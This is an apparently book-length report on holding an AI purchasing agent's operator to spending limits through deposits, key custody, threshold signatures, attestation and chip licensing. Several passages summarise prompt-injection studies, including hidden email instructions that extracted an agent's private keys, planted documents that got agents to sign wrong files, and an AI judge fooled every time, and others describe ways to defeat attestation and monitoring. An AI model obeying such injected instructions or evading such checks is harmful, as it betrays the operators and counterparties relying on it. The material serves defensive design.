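People may still need access on more than one of their own devices. *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, by Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest, describes a way for a person to give limited rights to a temporary key on her laptop that would be unsafe to use for somebody else. An operator has a similar need when it moves an agent to another server.

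None of this prevents relaying. The approved person can keep her key, type in her friend's questions and send him the answers. Relaying a film means sending the whole film, which Dwork and colleagues considered a real obstacle, but a language model's reply is usually only a few kilobytes, so it is very easy to relay. A daily limit helps a little, because every question she relays uses some of her own allowance.

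### A leaked key cannot become secret again

An honest firm can expose its key by accident. Suppose the server that runs the purchasing agent crashes on Sunday, and an engineer restores Saturday morning's backup. If the backup includes the daily count and the restored agent also has the wrong date, the agent may reuse slots. Poettering and Stebila warn that their scheme "provides no room for mistakes" and that honest signers have to keep a reliable list of what they have signed.

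A similar mistake led to penalties for 39 Ethereum validators in September 2025. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), the company Ankr had started a second copy of the validators during maintenance, and Ankr shut down the affected machines 28 minutes after SSV detected the penalties. If the validators had used signatures that leak their own keys, the shutdown would have come far too late, because a program can calculate a key from two such signatures in a moment.

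People also disagree about whether such mistakes deserve the full penalty. Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing* describes a dispute over two reportedly reputable validators on the Neutron network. On the related Cosmos chain, the software would have automatically taken part of their deposits and expelled them, but on Neutron the matter went to a vote. Voters can spare an honest operator or return its money, but they cannot make a published key secret again.

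Attackers can exploit the same weakness. A security advisory that GitLab lists as *GHSA-4jmp-x7mh-rgmr* (2025) warned that Babylon's protection against double signing does not work if an attacker can reach the program that signs votes. Without stealing the key, the attacker could have the program sign two conflicting votes and then calculate the key from the signatures. A competitor could ruin the software firm this way without stealing any money. Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026), in *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling*, reduce this risk by splitting the secret among several parties who must all take part in every use, but the secret can't be used if any of them is missing.

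A designer can also leave room for one mistake. Suppose the agent's 20 payments on Saturday are all points on a single curve instead of 20 separate lines. If the curve has degree 20, 20 points don't reveal its secret, but 21 points determine the curve. If the designer uses degree 21 instead, the agent can make one extra payment by accident, and only the 22nd exposes the key. All of Saturday's payments would need the same tag so that others could match them up. This matters for anonymous users but not for an agent the bank already knows. A dishonest operator gains one extra payment a day, worth at most $500.

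Poettering and Stebila suggest limiting the damage from a signer's first mistake. Signing a contradiction would reveal only half of an ordinary signing key. Forging signatures would still be difficult, but customers would have a clear warning and some time to switch to another signer. They call for a thorough analysis before anyone relies on this combination, because the keys depend on each other in unusual ways.

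### Access that lapses without fresh evidence

Exposure punishes a firm for what it signs, so a dishonest firm may prefer to sign nothing and let its records disappear. The manufacturer can discourage this by issuing an access grant that stops working unless evidence of good conduct keeps arriving. A missing record is then enough to end access, without anyone having to prove a breach.

Suppose the bank accepts an AI agent's payment order only if a witness has signed a renewal of the agent's permission to pay within the last six hours. The witness signs only after the firm sends the latest fingerprint of its log, proof that the earlier entries are unchanged, and a log entry for every payment in the bank's records. If the firm stops sending these on Saturday afternoon, the agent can no longer pay anyone by Saturday night.

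Six hours is still long enough to do damage, because the agent could spend two days' allowance if the period includes midnight. Limiting the number of payments instead would be safer. If each renewal covers the next five, the firm can leave at most five payments, or $2,500, out of its records before the bank stops paying. The agent can also make five legitimate payments while the witness is offline. A lower limit reduces the possible loss but allows fewer payments during an outage.

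The lapse alone may be too mild a penalty. If it costs the firm only $300 in fees, withholding records is again cheaper than a proven breach. The contract should therefore keep the deposit locked until the missing records arrive, and take it if they are still missing after, say, two weeks. An honest firm with a broken connection would lose a weekend's fees but could recover everything else by sending its records late.

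Babylon also has a milder penalty for failing to vote than for signing two conflicting votes, which costs an operator money. Zellic's *Module*, part of a security review of the network, explains that an operator who fails to vote for too long is suspended for a fixed time.

More witnesses would reduce false alarms. If each of three is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, and any two can renew the grant, renewals fail about 0.03% of the time. The firm would also have to corrupt two witnesses to get a false renewal. If any one witness could renew the grant, renewals would fail only about once in a million attempts, but the firm would have to corrupt only one witness. Extra witnesses don't help when the firm's own internet connection fails, because that cuts off all of them.

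A saboteur can cause such a failure on purpose by flooding the firm's connection with traffic until the renewal runs out, which stops the factory's purchases. The manufacturer can limit the harm by having the grant shrink after a lapse instead of ending. For example, the agent might still be able to spend $100 a day with each of two suppliers of essential parts. A dishonest firm could then still spend up to $200 a day, but a saboteur could no longer stop every purchase.

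The same choice arises on a much larger scale when other people depend on the system that loses access, as they would with proposed licences that switch off AI chips unless someone renews them. Zellic's *Delayed voting-power updates for slashed validators* reports that some of Babylon's validators keep their full voting power for a while after a penalty. Babylon Labs decided against removing it immediately. If an honest validator lost its vote through a configuration error, attackers' share of the remaining votes could rise above one third, enough to stop the network.

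## Who should hold the keys?

The deposit contract takes the software firm's $10,000 when somebody submits a $900 order signed with the agent's key. A thief who had copied that key could sign such an order himself and collect the accuser's $500 reward, and the contract could not detect that the firm was innocent. The purchasing agent's system depends on five keys, and a thief could gain something different from each.

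| What the key signs | Usual holder | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The manufacturer | Act without permission, by signing a $50,000 grant for an agent of his own |
| Payment orders | The software firm | Pay listed suppliers, or frame the firm by signing a $900 order |
| Log entries | The firm's logging program | Add false entries, or frame the firm by signing two versions of one entry |
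| Witness statements | The bank or a timestamping service | Help to erase a breach by vouching for a rewritten log |
| Changes to the penalty contract | Whoever set up the contract | Cancel the penalty, or take an honest firm's deposit |

A dishonest key holder can do everything a key thief can, so the software firm should never hold the witness's key. It can reasonably hold the key for payment orders, since it loses its deposit if someone misuses that key.

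Using one key for several jobs would combine these risks. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a program that uses separate keys to sign a person's approvals, an agent's actions and the record of those actions. The agent also gets a different key for each outside service, so a thief who steals the bank key can't use it at a parts marketplace. Nobody has built the full design yet.

### Where to keep the agent's key

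| Holder of the agent's key | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Very little | Hidden instructions can make the agent reveal the key |
| The operator, out of the agent's reach | A misled agent cannot leak the key | The operator's staff can sign whatever they like |
| A separate signing device | Nobody can copy the key | The device may sign a harmful request |
| An outside party | The operator cannot sign alone | The outsider may be dishonest or offline |
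| Several holders together | One bad holder is not enough | Holders may collude or share a weakness |

Many agents can read the keys they use. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites a case in which instructions hidden in an email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, an agent framework, in under five minutes. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the programming tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for them. A software vault reduces this risk, but the key still enters the computer's memory whenever a program uses it.

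A signing device keeps the key inside and gives out only signatures. Sambrook and Sovio tested how much this helps by planting instructions in documents that three AI models read. For their main tests, they simulated the device in software. When the key was in an ordinary file, 8 of 36 attempts to make the AI agent reveal it succeeded. When the key was in the device but there were no further checks, 18 of 108 attempts to get the wrong file signed succeeded. With the key in the device and all the researchers' checks in place, none of the 144 attacks worked.

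The most reliable check compared each document with a hash that the operator had registered before the agent read anything from outside. This check works only if the operator knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign. Otherwise the system asks a person to approve the request and refuses if nobody answers, which would stop all purchases over a long weekend. An AI judge also reviewed the requests, but it approved a substitute document with a plausible name in all 60 trials.

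For the purchasing agent, the device could check each order against the grant instead of against an exact hash. It could then sign without a person present, but it would also sign a $480 order to supplier 14 that the agent had placed because of a hidden instruction.

### An agent without keys or policy

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) moves the keys, passwords and rules to a gateway, a separate computer that the agent can send requests to but cannot read or change.

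1. A user sends the agent a message with a code computed from a secret that she shares with the gateway. The gateway checks the code.
2. The agent asks the gateway for an action and cites the user's message.
3. The gateway checks whether this user may request this action, whether details such as the recipient are allowed, and whether the agent has made too many requests.
4. If everything passes, the gateway can add the password that the outside service needs and forward the request.

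Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 AI models. The 14 models that faced all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused only half. The gateway blocked every forbidden action that the models attempted. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the gateway's rules denied those actions to the user in question. The finding is still useful because it shows that, with the gateway in place, whether a forbidden action went through no longer depended on the model.

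A simulated banking test is closer to the purchasing agent's situation, because the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven actions that two models attempted for an attacker, but also one legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so the test could not show that the gateway reduced successful attacks.

Kodathala also describes several gaps. Agents that kept their built-in tools used those and never consulted the gateway, so the operator has to switch the tools off, or at least keep every password on the gateway so that bypassing it gains little. Anyone who takes over the gateway defeats the design, and a series of permitted actions can still add up to harm. The codes on users' messages, like the shared-key codes in Schneier and Kelsey's logs, would not convince an outsider, so imposing a penalty would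 require digital signatures instead.

The design also works only while a person is around. Each request must cite a recent message from a user, so the purchasing agent would stop some time after the buyers went home on Friday. A program could sign messages over the weekend, but somebody would have to protect that program's key.

If the software firm runs the gateway, the agent can't change the rules, but the firm's staff can. The manufacturer or its bank would be a better choice.

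*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a similar go-between, which ties each permission to one identified program. A thief who copies the permission to another machine can't use it there.

### Signing with a split key

The parties can also split a key so that no single company controls it. In threshold signing, each holder has a share of the key, a set number of holders must cooperate to sign, and nobody reassembles the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method.

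Suppose the manufacturer, the software firm, the bank, an insurer and an auditor share the key that can change the penalty contract, and any three of them can use it. As with the secret on a line, the shares are points on a curve, here a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In a toy version modulo 97, the key is 42 and the curve is

$$y = 42 + 7x + 3x^2 \pmod{97}.$$

The five holders receive as their shares the values at $x=1$ to $5$, which are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. Two shares reveal nothing about the key, but the first three determine it, since $3\times52-3\times68+90=42$. Those three holders can use this relationship to sign without showing each other their shares.

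1. Each holder picks a random number for this signature only, here 5, 8 and 20, and sends a commitment to it to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends all three the message and the full set of commitments. Everyone hashes these together with the public key to get the same number, say 10.
3. Each holder decides whether to approve the message. If so, it combines its random number, the hash and its share:

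$$5+10\times3\times52=13,\qquad 8-10\times3\times68=5,\qquad 20+10\times90=47 \pmod{97}.$$

4. The coordinator adds the results and gets 65. Someone with the whole key would get the same number, since $(5+8+20)+10\times42=453$, which leaves a remainder of 65.

The real protocol uses very large numbers, and each holder picks two random numbers instead of one to block a forgery attack that affected earlier methods. If one party creates and hands out the shares, that party briefly knows the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the shares jointly.

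Anyone can check the combined signature with a single public key. This simplifies the contract's check, but the signature doesn't show which three holders took part, so each holder should also sign its approval with its own separate key.

A split key can also enforce a rule directly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes wallets in which one signer is a program that signs only if a payment meets the limits. If the bank ran such a program, the software firm could not produce a valid $900 order without it.

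### When several holders fail together

Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance of losing control of its share to an attacker. If these failures are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least three shares is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx0.00116,$$

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key in one place. Requiring all five holders would make theft rarer still. But if each holder also had a 5% chance of losing its share in, say, a disk failure, the key would become unusable 23% of the time. The 3-of-5 arrangement survives any two losses.

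Shared software undoes much of this protection. If all five holders use the same signing program, and there is an additional 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that exposes every copy, the total risk rises almost tenfold, to about 1.1%. A shared employer can be worse, because if three of the holders work for the software firm and do what their manager says, the firm can sign without the other two.

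In March 2022, thieves took more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network that required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. The company Sky Mavis controlled four of the keys, and an old permission that nobody had cancelled let it sign with a fifth. The thieves therefore had to do little more than break into one company, and nobody noticed the theft for six days.

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness in less dramatic forms. A developer who puts each share on a different cloud service still has the administrator's password for all of them. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers often split a key among several signing devices, but the ones in the survey installed and ran all the devices themselves, and customers could not check the arrangement.

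Control can be split between independent organisations, but this is slow to arrange. The makers of the Firefox browser collect usage statistics privately by running one server while a separate non-profit runs the other. When Meta built a comparable system with its advertisers, adding each new advertiser initially took months. Dauterman and colleagues propose using different makes of trusted hardware to show customers what code each holder runs. This would not protect against a bug in code that all the holders share.

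### The key that can cancel the penalty

Developers of a smart contract often keep an administrator key that lets them replace its rules. If the software firm held this key, it could raise the contract's threshold from $500 to $5,000 on Monday night and get its deposit back on Wednesday. If the manufacturer held it, it could rewrite the contract to accept any order as proof of a breach.

The two companies could do without an administrator key, but then nobody could fix a programming mistake that locked up the deposit. Dauterman and colleagues describe the same problem for companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers. A company that locks itself out of its own machines protects them from later tampering but can no longer repair bugs.

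One compromise is to apply rule changes only to future deposits, so that administrators cannot change the rules for a deposit made on Friday before its lock ends on Wednesday. Administrators may still need an emergency power to stop a faulty contract from paying out. Using that power should also extend the lock, because otherwise an administrator friendly to the firm could pause the contract until Wednesday and let the firm get its deposit back.

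Splitting the administrator key among five independent holders makes either abuse harder, but it does not protect a deposit held in stablecoins from the issuer. The largest stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at any address, which in effect gives them another administrator key.

### "Someone stole my key"

When the manufacturer produces the $900 order, the software firm may reply that a thief signed it. The signature can't disprove this, because it shows that somebody used the key but not who. A signing device can rule out copying of the key if the hardware works, but the firm could still claim that a malicious program used the device to sign the order. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't certify which program requested a signature.

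In Ganesan's design, every signature includes a counter that must be higher than the last. If a thief copies the key and signs number 41, and the agent later signs its own number 41, the bank sees the repeat and cancels the key. The repeat suggests that someone copied the key, but it doesn't show who. A dishonest firm could copy its own key to support a false claim of theft.

The contract can avoid the question by making the firm responsible for every order that a witness recorded before the firm reported the theft, and for none recorded afterwards. Both times have to come from outside the firm, because a thief could backdate an order and the firm could backdate its report. A smart contract can apply this rule automatically by comparing the witness's timestamp on the order with the report's timestamp on the ledger. Cancelling the agent's key should also cancel any permissions the agent has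 passed to other agents, as happens in *Delegation Without Trust*.

This rule can punish an honest firm. If a thief copies its key on Saturday and the staff notice on Tuesday, the firm loses its deposit over orders it never placed. The main argument for the rule is that the firm chose how to store the key, while the manufacturer had no say. Any guilty firm could also claim an exemption for theft. Even a discount for prompt reporting is risky, because a guilty firm could falsely report a theft before anyone accuses it.

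The law tends to take more account of the circumstances. Under the United Nations' 2001 model law on electronic signatures, key holders must take reasonable care and report a suspected theft without undue delay, and they are responsible if they don't. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers business payment orders. The customer generally bears the loss from a forged order if it and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the forger was not someone it had entrusted with its payments and did not get in through a source it controlled. A smart contract can't weigh such evidence the way a court can, so a firm that wants this defence needs a mediated penalty.

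Shorter-lived keys reduce the problem under any of these rules. If the agent's key expires every midnight, a thief who copies it on Saturday can't use it on Sunday.

### Selling a key that keeps working

A key holder could also sell its key and claim it was stolen. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a penalty would deter such a sale. Its main example is a committee whose members each hold part of a key for decrypting blockchain transactions. Users encrypt their transactions so that nobody can trade ahead of them, and the committee decrypts each batch once the order of its transactions is fixed. If enough members cooperate, they can sell a trader the ability to decrypt early.

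The members commit the breach once, but the buyer profits in every round in which the key still works, and pays accordingly. The basic penalty condition compares the penalty with the gain from a single act. Here the gain has to include all the later rounds. If $\kappa$ is the penalty, $v_r$ the value of early access in round $r$, $\delta$ the discount factor, and $R(t)$ the set of rounds that a sale in round $t$ opens up, the penalty deters the sale exactly when

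$$\kappa \;\ge\; \sum_{r\in R(t)}\delta^{\,r-t}\,v_r \qquad\text{for every round } t.$$

Without discounting, deterring the sale of a key that works for $T$ equally valuable rounds takes $T$ times the penalty required for a key that works for one. In Lin and colleagues' worked example, access is worth $50,000 a round and the discount factor is 0.95. Deterring the sale of a key that never expires takes a $1,000,000 penalty. Replacing the key every four rounds reduces the required penalty to about $185,000, and replacing it every round reduces it to $50,000.

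These figures assume that sellers always pay the penalty. If investigators trace only 40% of sales, each penalty has to be 2.5 times as large. When three of five holders must cooperate, and a larger group would earn no more, each holder has to put up a third of the total. If every sale is traced, each holder's share is about $333,000 for the permanent key or $17,000 for one that lasts a single round.

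The value of a round is hard to estimate. Lin and colleagues use data on 196,691 attacks in which Ethereum traders profited by placing trades around someone else's. The median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084. For a key that lasts 32 blocks, the required penalty is $770 based on the median but about $643,000 based on the largest, so a deposit sized for a typical attack would be far too small to deter the most profitable ones.

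The same reasoning applies to signing keys. Suppose a dishonest supplier on the manufacturer's list could make $1,000 a day by using the purchasing agent's key to order goods it never delivers. A 30-day key is worth up to $30,000 to that supplier, while a one-day key is worth $1,000. Even if detection were certain, the software firm's $10,000 deposit would deter the sale of the one-day key but not the 30-day key.

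Daily keys help only if the seller can't also supply future ones. In Shutter, a system for encrypting blockchain transactions, the committee derives each period's key from shares of a longer-lived key, so members who sell those shares let the buyer decrypt transactions from many periods. Keeping the shares in devices that never release them doesn't prevent this, because a member can hand over the device. Lin and colleagues therefore require that each device work only for the current period and that the system replace the devices as soon as a sale becomes known.

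Their model also assumes that every sale becomes public and that the sellers lose their place on the committee. An unidentified seller would receive the next key too and could sell it to the same buyer.

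## How far can trusted hardware be relied on?

The manufacturer can require the software firm to use an approved AI model and an approved logging program, but both run on the firm's computers. If the manufacturer asks those computers for a hash of their software, a modified program can send the hash of the approved version. Proofs that need no special hardware can show which model produced a reply, but they multiply computing costs and can't show that the logging program recorded every message.

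Trusted hardware provides a check that takes less computation and also covers ordinary programs. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor, along with circuits that use the key only to sign descriptions of the software the processor is running. The software firm owns the processor, but if the design works, the firm can't read the key or get a false description signed.

### Remote attestation, step by step

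A remote attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software that hardware is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general architecture in which each piece of software measures the next before starting it. For the purchasing agent, this could work as follows.

1. When the server starts, code that the chip maker fixed in read-only memory hashes the first program, records the hash and starts the program. That program does the same with the next one, until the agent's own software is running. The hashes can form a chain, as in a tamper-evident log, and the last one is the final measurement.
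2. The agent's software generates a new key pair, and the manufacturer sends a random number. The chip signs the random number, the final measurement and the new public key.
3. The manufacturer checks the chip maker's certificate, which confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the manufacturer encrypts the agent's payment key with the new public key and sends it. Only the measured software can decrypt it.

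If an employee of the firm changes one line of the agent's program, the measurement changes and the payment key never arrives. The random number stops the firm from submitting last week's report. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company installs its AI model on devices that customers own. The company releases the model's decryption key only after an attestation, so the customers can't inspect the model.

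An AI server usually has two kinds of processor to check. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, describes a system that summarises private messages. The system's ordinary software runs in a virtual machine on an AMD processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the rest of the server. The AI model runs on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). The virtual machine obtains the GPU's own signed report, compares it with values that Nvidia supplies, and shuts down if they differ.

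Nothing measures the code in read-only memory. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust. The party checking the report normally accepts this component because the chip maker vouches for it. Attestation therefore lets the manufacturer rely on AMD or Nvidia instead of the software firm.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation, like a proof of which model ran, is not evidence that the approved software works well. The measurement can also leave out important data. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in WhatsApp's system before it launched. In one of them, the system read a settings file after taking the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used the file to load malicious code unnoticed. If the purchasing agent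 read its $500 limit from an unmeasured file, the firm could raise the limit to $5,000 and still pass every attestation.

The signed reports also contained nothing new for each connection, so an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have kept its report and keys and impersonated it indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from the user's phone to each report. Before the launch, it fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the basic idea, but expected other systems to contain similar mistakes.

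Even a flawless attestation covers only one machine, so, like the agent's log, it misses telephone instructions and payments made without the agent. The firm could also run an unapproved agent on a second server. The manufacturer can prevent that agent from making payments by telling the bank to accept only orders signed with the key the manufacturer released. But this would not enforce a contract term that forbids the firm to train AI models on the manufacturer's invoices. If the firm has a copy of the invoices, it can train on a second server without a key, and the first server's reports will still be valid.

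### Where companies already use it

Confidential computing protects data from a machine's owner while the machine is processing it. It has become practical for AI because recent GPUs, like ordinary processors, support attestation.

Apple uses attestation for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It promised that devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders download each release, run it and check that the public log is consistent. WhatsApp's system works similarly, and the internet company Cloudflare runs its log.

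The public log is meant to deter the service's own operator. To read one person's messages, Meta would need altered software, and the person's phone would refuse software whose measurement was missing from the log. Meta could add the altered version to the log, but then anyone could find it, and Meta couldn't deny having published it. For this to work, somebody has to check the log, and outsiders need to be able to rebuild the published program from its source code. Trail of Bits found that Meta had not fully made such rebuilding possible.

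These systems have gaps inside the machine too. Meta acknowledges that its Nvidia GPUs don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. For protection, it relies partly on the chips' packaging, the speed of the connections and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. Nvidia advertises protection across an entire rack of 72 GPUs in its newer Vera Rubin system, which matters because the largest models need many GPUs. However, the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed an Nvidia talk that described the difficulty of attesting so many parts as one system.

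The main attempt at a standard for AI agents is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The Linux Foundation (2026) took it over from the company OPAQUE in August. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it. A TRACE record ties together the hardware environment, the software, the policies in force, the types of data and the tools the agent used. agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a draft that includes a public registry built on a Merkle tree and a program that enforces policy each time an agent calls a tool.

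With TRACE, the manufacturer could receive a signed record showing that version 3 of the spending rule was in force when the agent paid for bearings. The record can cover only what passes through the attested software, so OPAQUE's chief executive went too far in telling Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". The developers' library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the figure is weak evidence of use. Infosecurity Magazine also reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had withdrawn a statement about which group would host the technical work.

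### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat trusted hardware protections on servers if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. TEE.fail, a later attack by the WireTap group, extended that work to newer servers.

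| Attack | Protections it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel's SGX | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and, through them, Nvidia's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |

The cost figures are from KU Leuven for Battering RAM, from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) for WireTap, and from SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* for TEE.fail.

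The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that describes the approved software while the machine runs something else. Nvidia's GPU attestation depends on the protected virtual machine on the main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's security can also run AI models without the promised protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the keys came from fully updated machines, so keeping the software up to date doesn't prevent the theft.

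Both chip makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, though it pointed to a feature of its newer chips that gives additional protection against Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide a fix.

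Many customers expected more. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what this hardware is supposed to protect against. He has some support from the industry's own definition, quoted in Meta's guide, under which the parties to be kept out may include system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access.

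A full repair requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current chips encrypt memory, which software can't change. Older chips remain a problem as long as anyone accepts their reports. When a researcher said he had extracted an important key from one of Intel's older platforms, Intel (2026) replied in April that he had exploited flaws known since as early as 2017 on machines without current protections.

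### When the rule-breaker owns the machine

A cloud provider that hosts thousands of customers has little reason to attack its own servers for one of them, but the software firm may have a very good reason to attack its own, because it could take up to $30,000 over the long weekend with the help of a listed supplier. If the agent runs on a server in the firm's office, attestation means that cheating also requires perhaps $1,000 of equipment and some expertise. The firm can then use the stolen key against all its customers, so the cost per breach soon becomes very small.

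A larger deposit doesn't solve this. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace, so if the false reports are the only evidence anyone checks, the chance of detection is close to zero.

The manufacturer is better protected if it limits which machines it accepts. If it accepts any genuine AMD processor, the firm can buy one server, extract its key in private and use that key to sign reports for all its other machines. If the manufacturer accepts only certain processors in a bank's or cloud provider's data centre, the firm has to get physical access to one of them. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction when physical possession makes attacks possible, and Intel advises customers to find out how well the platforms they trust are protected. *TEE Anchor* proposes that both the chip maker and the organisation running a machine should vouch for it.

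The manufacturer then relies on the data centre's guards and technicians. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes of attack. But bribing a technician is much riskier for the firm than experimenting in its own office, because the technician may report it. The data centre also risks losing its whole business.

An automatic penalty shouldn't depend on attestation alone. Anyone with a stolen key can forge a signed report, so a guilty firm can always escape if the deposit contract accepts a report as proof of innocence, and a thief can frame an honest firm if the contract accepts one as proof of guilt. The bank's own record already covers payments, so attestation is most useful for facts the bank can't see, such as which model chose the supplier and what it had read.

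### Rules for rival companies and states

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size without telling each other. Neither will let the other's inspectors read its code, and they share no court or police. Each owns its machines and can spend far more than $1,000 on breaking into them. Two rival companies could have much the same problem if neither trusted the other's government.

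Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design, so several proposals put the controls in the chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence. The software permissions that lapse depend on a bank to refuse the next payment, but a chip with an expired licence would itself stop working.

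A licence could be a short signed message that contains the chip's serial number, a licence number and an amount of computation. If the chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, 90 days of full use take about

$$10^{15}\times 7.8\times10^{6}=7.8\times10^{21}$$

operations. The chip counts down from this number and then waits for the next licence. Because it counts operations and not days, the owner gains nothing by disconnecting it from the internet or changing its clock. The serial number stops owners from sharing a licence, and the chip accepts each licence number only once. If smugglers take the chip to another country, the licensing body stops renewing its licence. The chip would run for at most another 90 days at full speed, or 180 days at half speed.

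A licence of this kind limits how much the chip computes but not what it computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. An enclosure would protect both. The second processor could either report whether the owner complied or block work that breaks the rules, and the parties could change the rules later by signing an update.

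A rule on the size of a training run is hard to check chip by chip. If the limit is $10^{26}$ operations, a run on 10,000 chips reaches it when each chip has done only $10^{22}$, which looks harmless by itself. The monitoring processors would have to exchange signed totals and establish which chips were working on the same model. An owner might try to disguise one large run as many small ones.

### Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

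A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage if someone opens it, like a seal on an electricity meter. The owner is penalised only if an inspector sees the damage and someone acts on it. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that erase the chip's secret keys if someone breaks in. Without those keys the chip can no longer attest or accept a licence, so its owner automatically loses the use of it.

Banks have long used small tamper-responding devices to protect keys. The highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 standard requires such a device to detect a break-in from any direction and immediately erase its secrets. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce a lot of heat, need fast connections to thousands of other chips, and need repairs. If 0.1% of enclosures wrongly erased their keys each year, the owner of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year.

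Losing a chip deters a small company more than a state. If a state's engineers ruined 50 chips while learning to open an enclosure without setting off its sensors, they would lose $1.5 million, a tiny part of the cost of a large data centre. They could then open the rest without ruining the chips. Tamper-responding enclosures therefore still need inspections, preferably by people who know of marks on the enclosures that the engineers don't know about.

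Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, just as an outsider can re-run a random sample of AI results. If a state has tampered with 1% of its chips, inspecting 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise an altered chip and that the state can't predict which chips they will choose.

The sample also has to come from a complete list. Unlisted chips in a secret data centre would never be sampled, just as a perfect hash chain can't reveal a payment nobody logged. A second record can help here too, because inspectors could compare the number of chips in declared data centres with the number that factories produced and sold. They would still have to account for chips made before the agreement, broken chips and any factories the states had hidden.

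### Laws and pilots in late 2026

The bill closest to passing deals with where chips are, not what they compute. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the Commerce Department waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

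Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The March text gave the department up to a year to do this and allowed periodic inspections as one method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and random inspections would address it.

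Another acceptable way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets the chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. The owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone steals the chip's signing key, because a computer in Singapore could then sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

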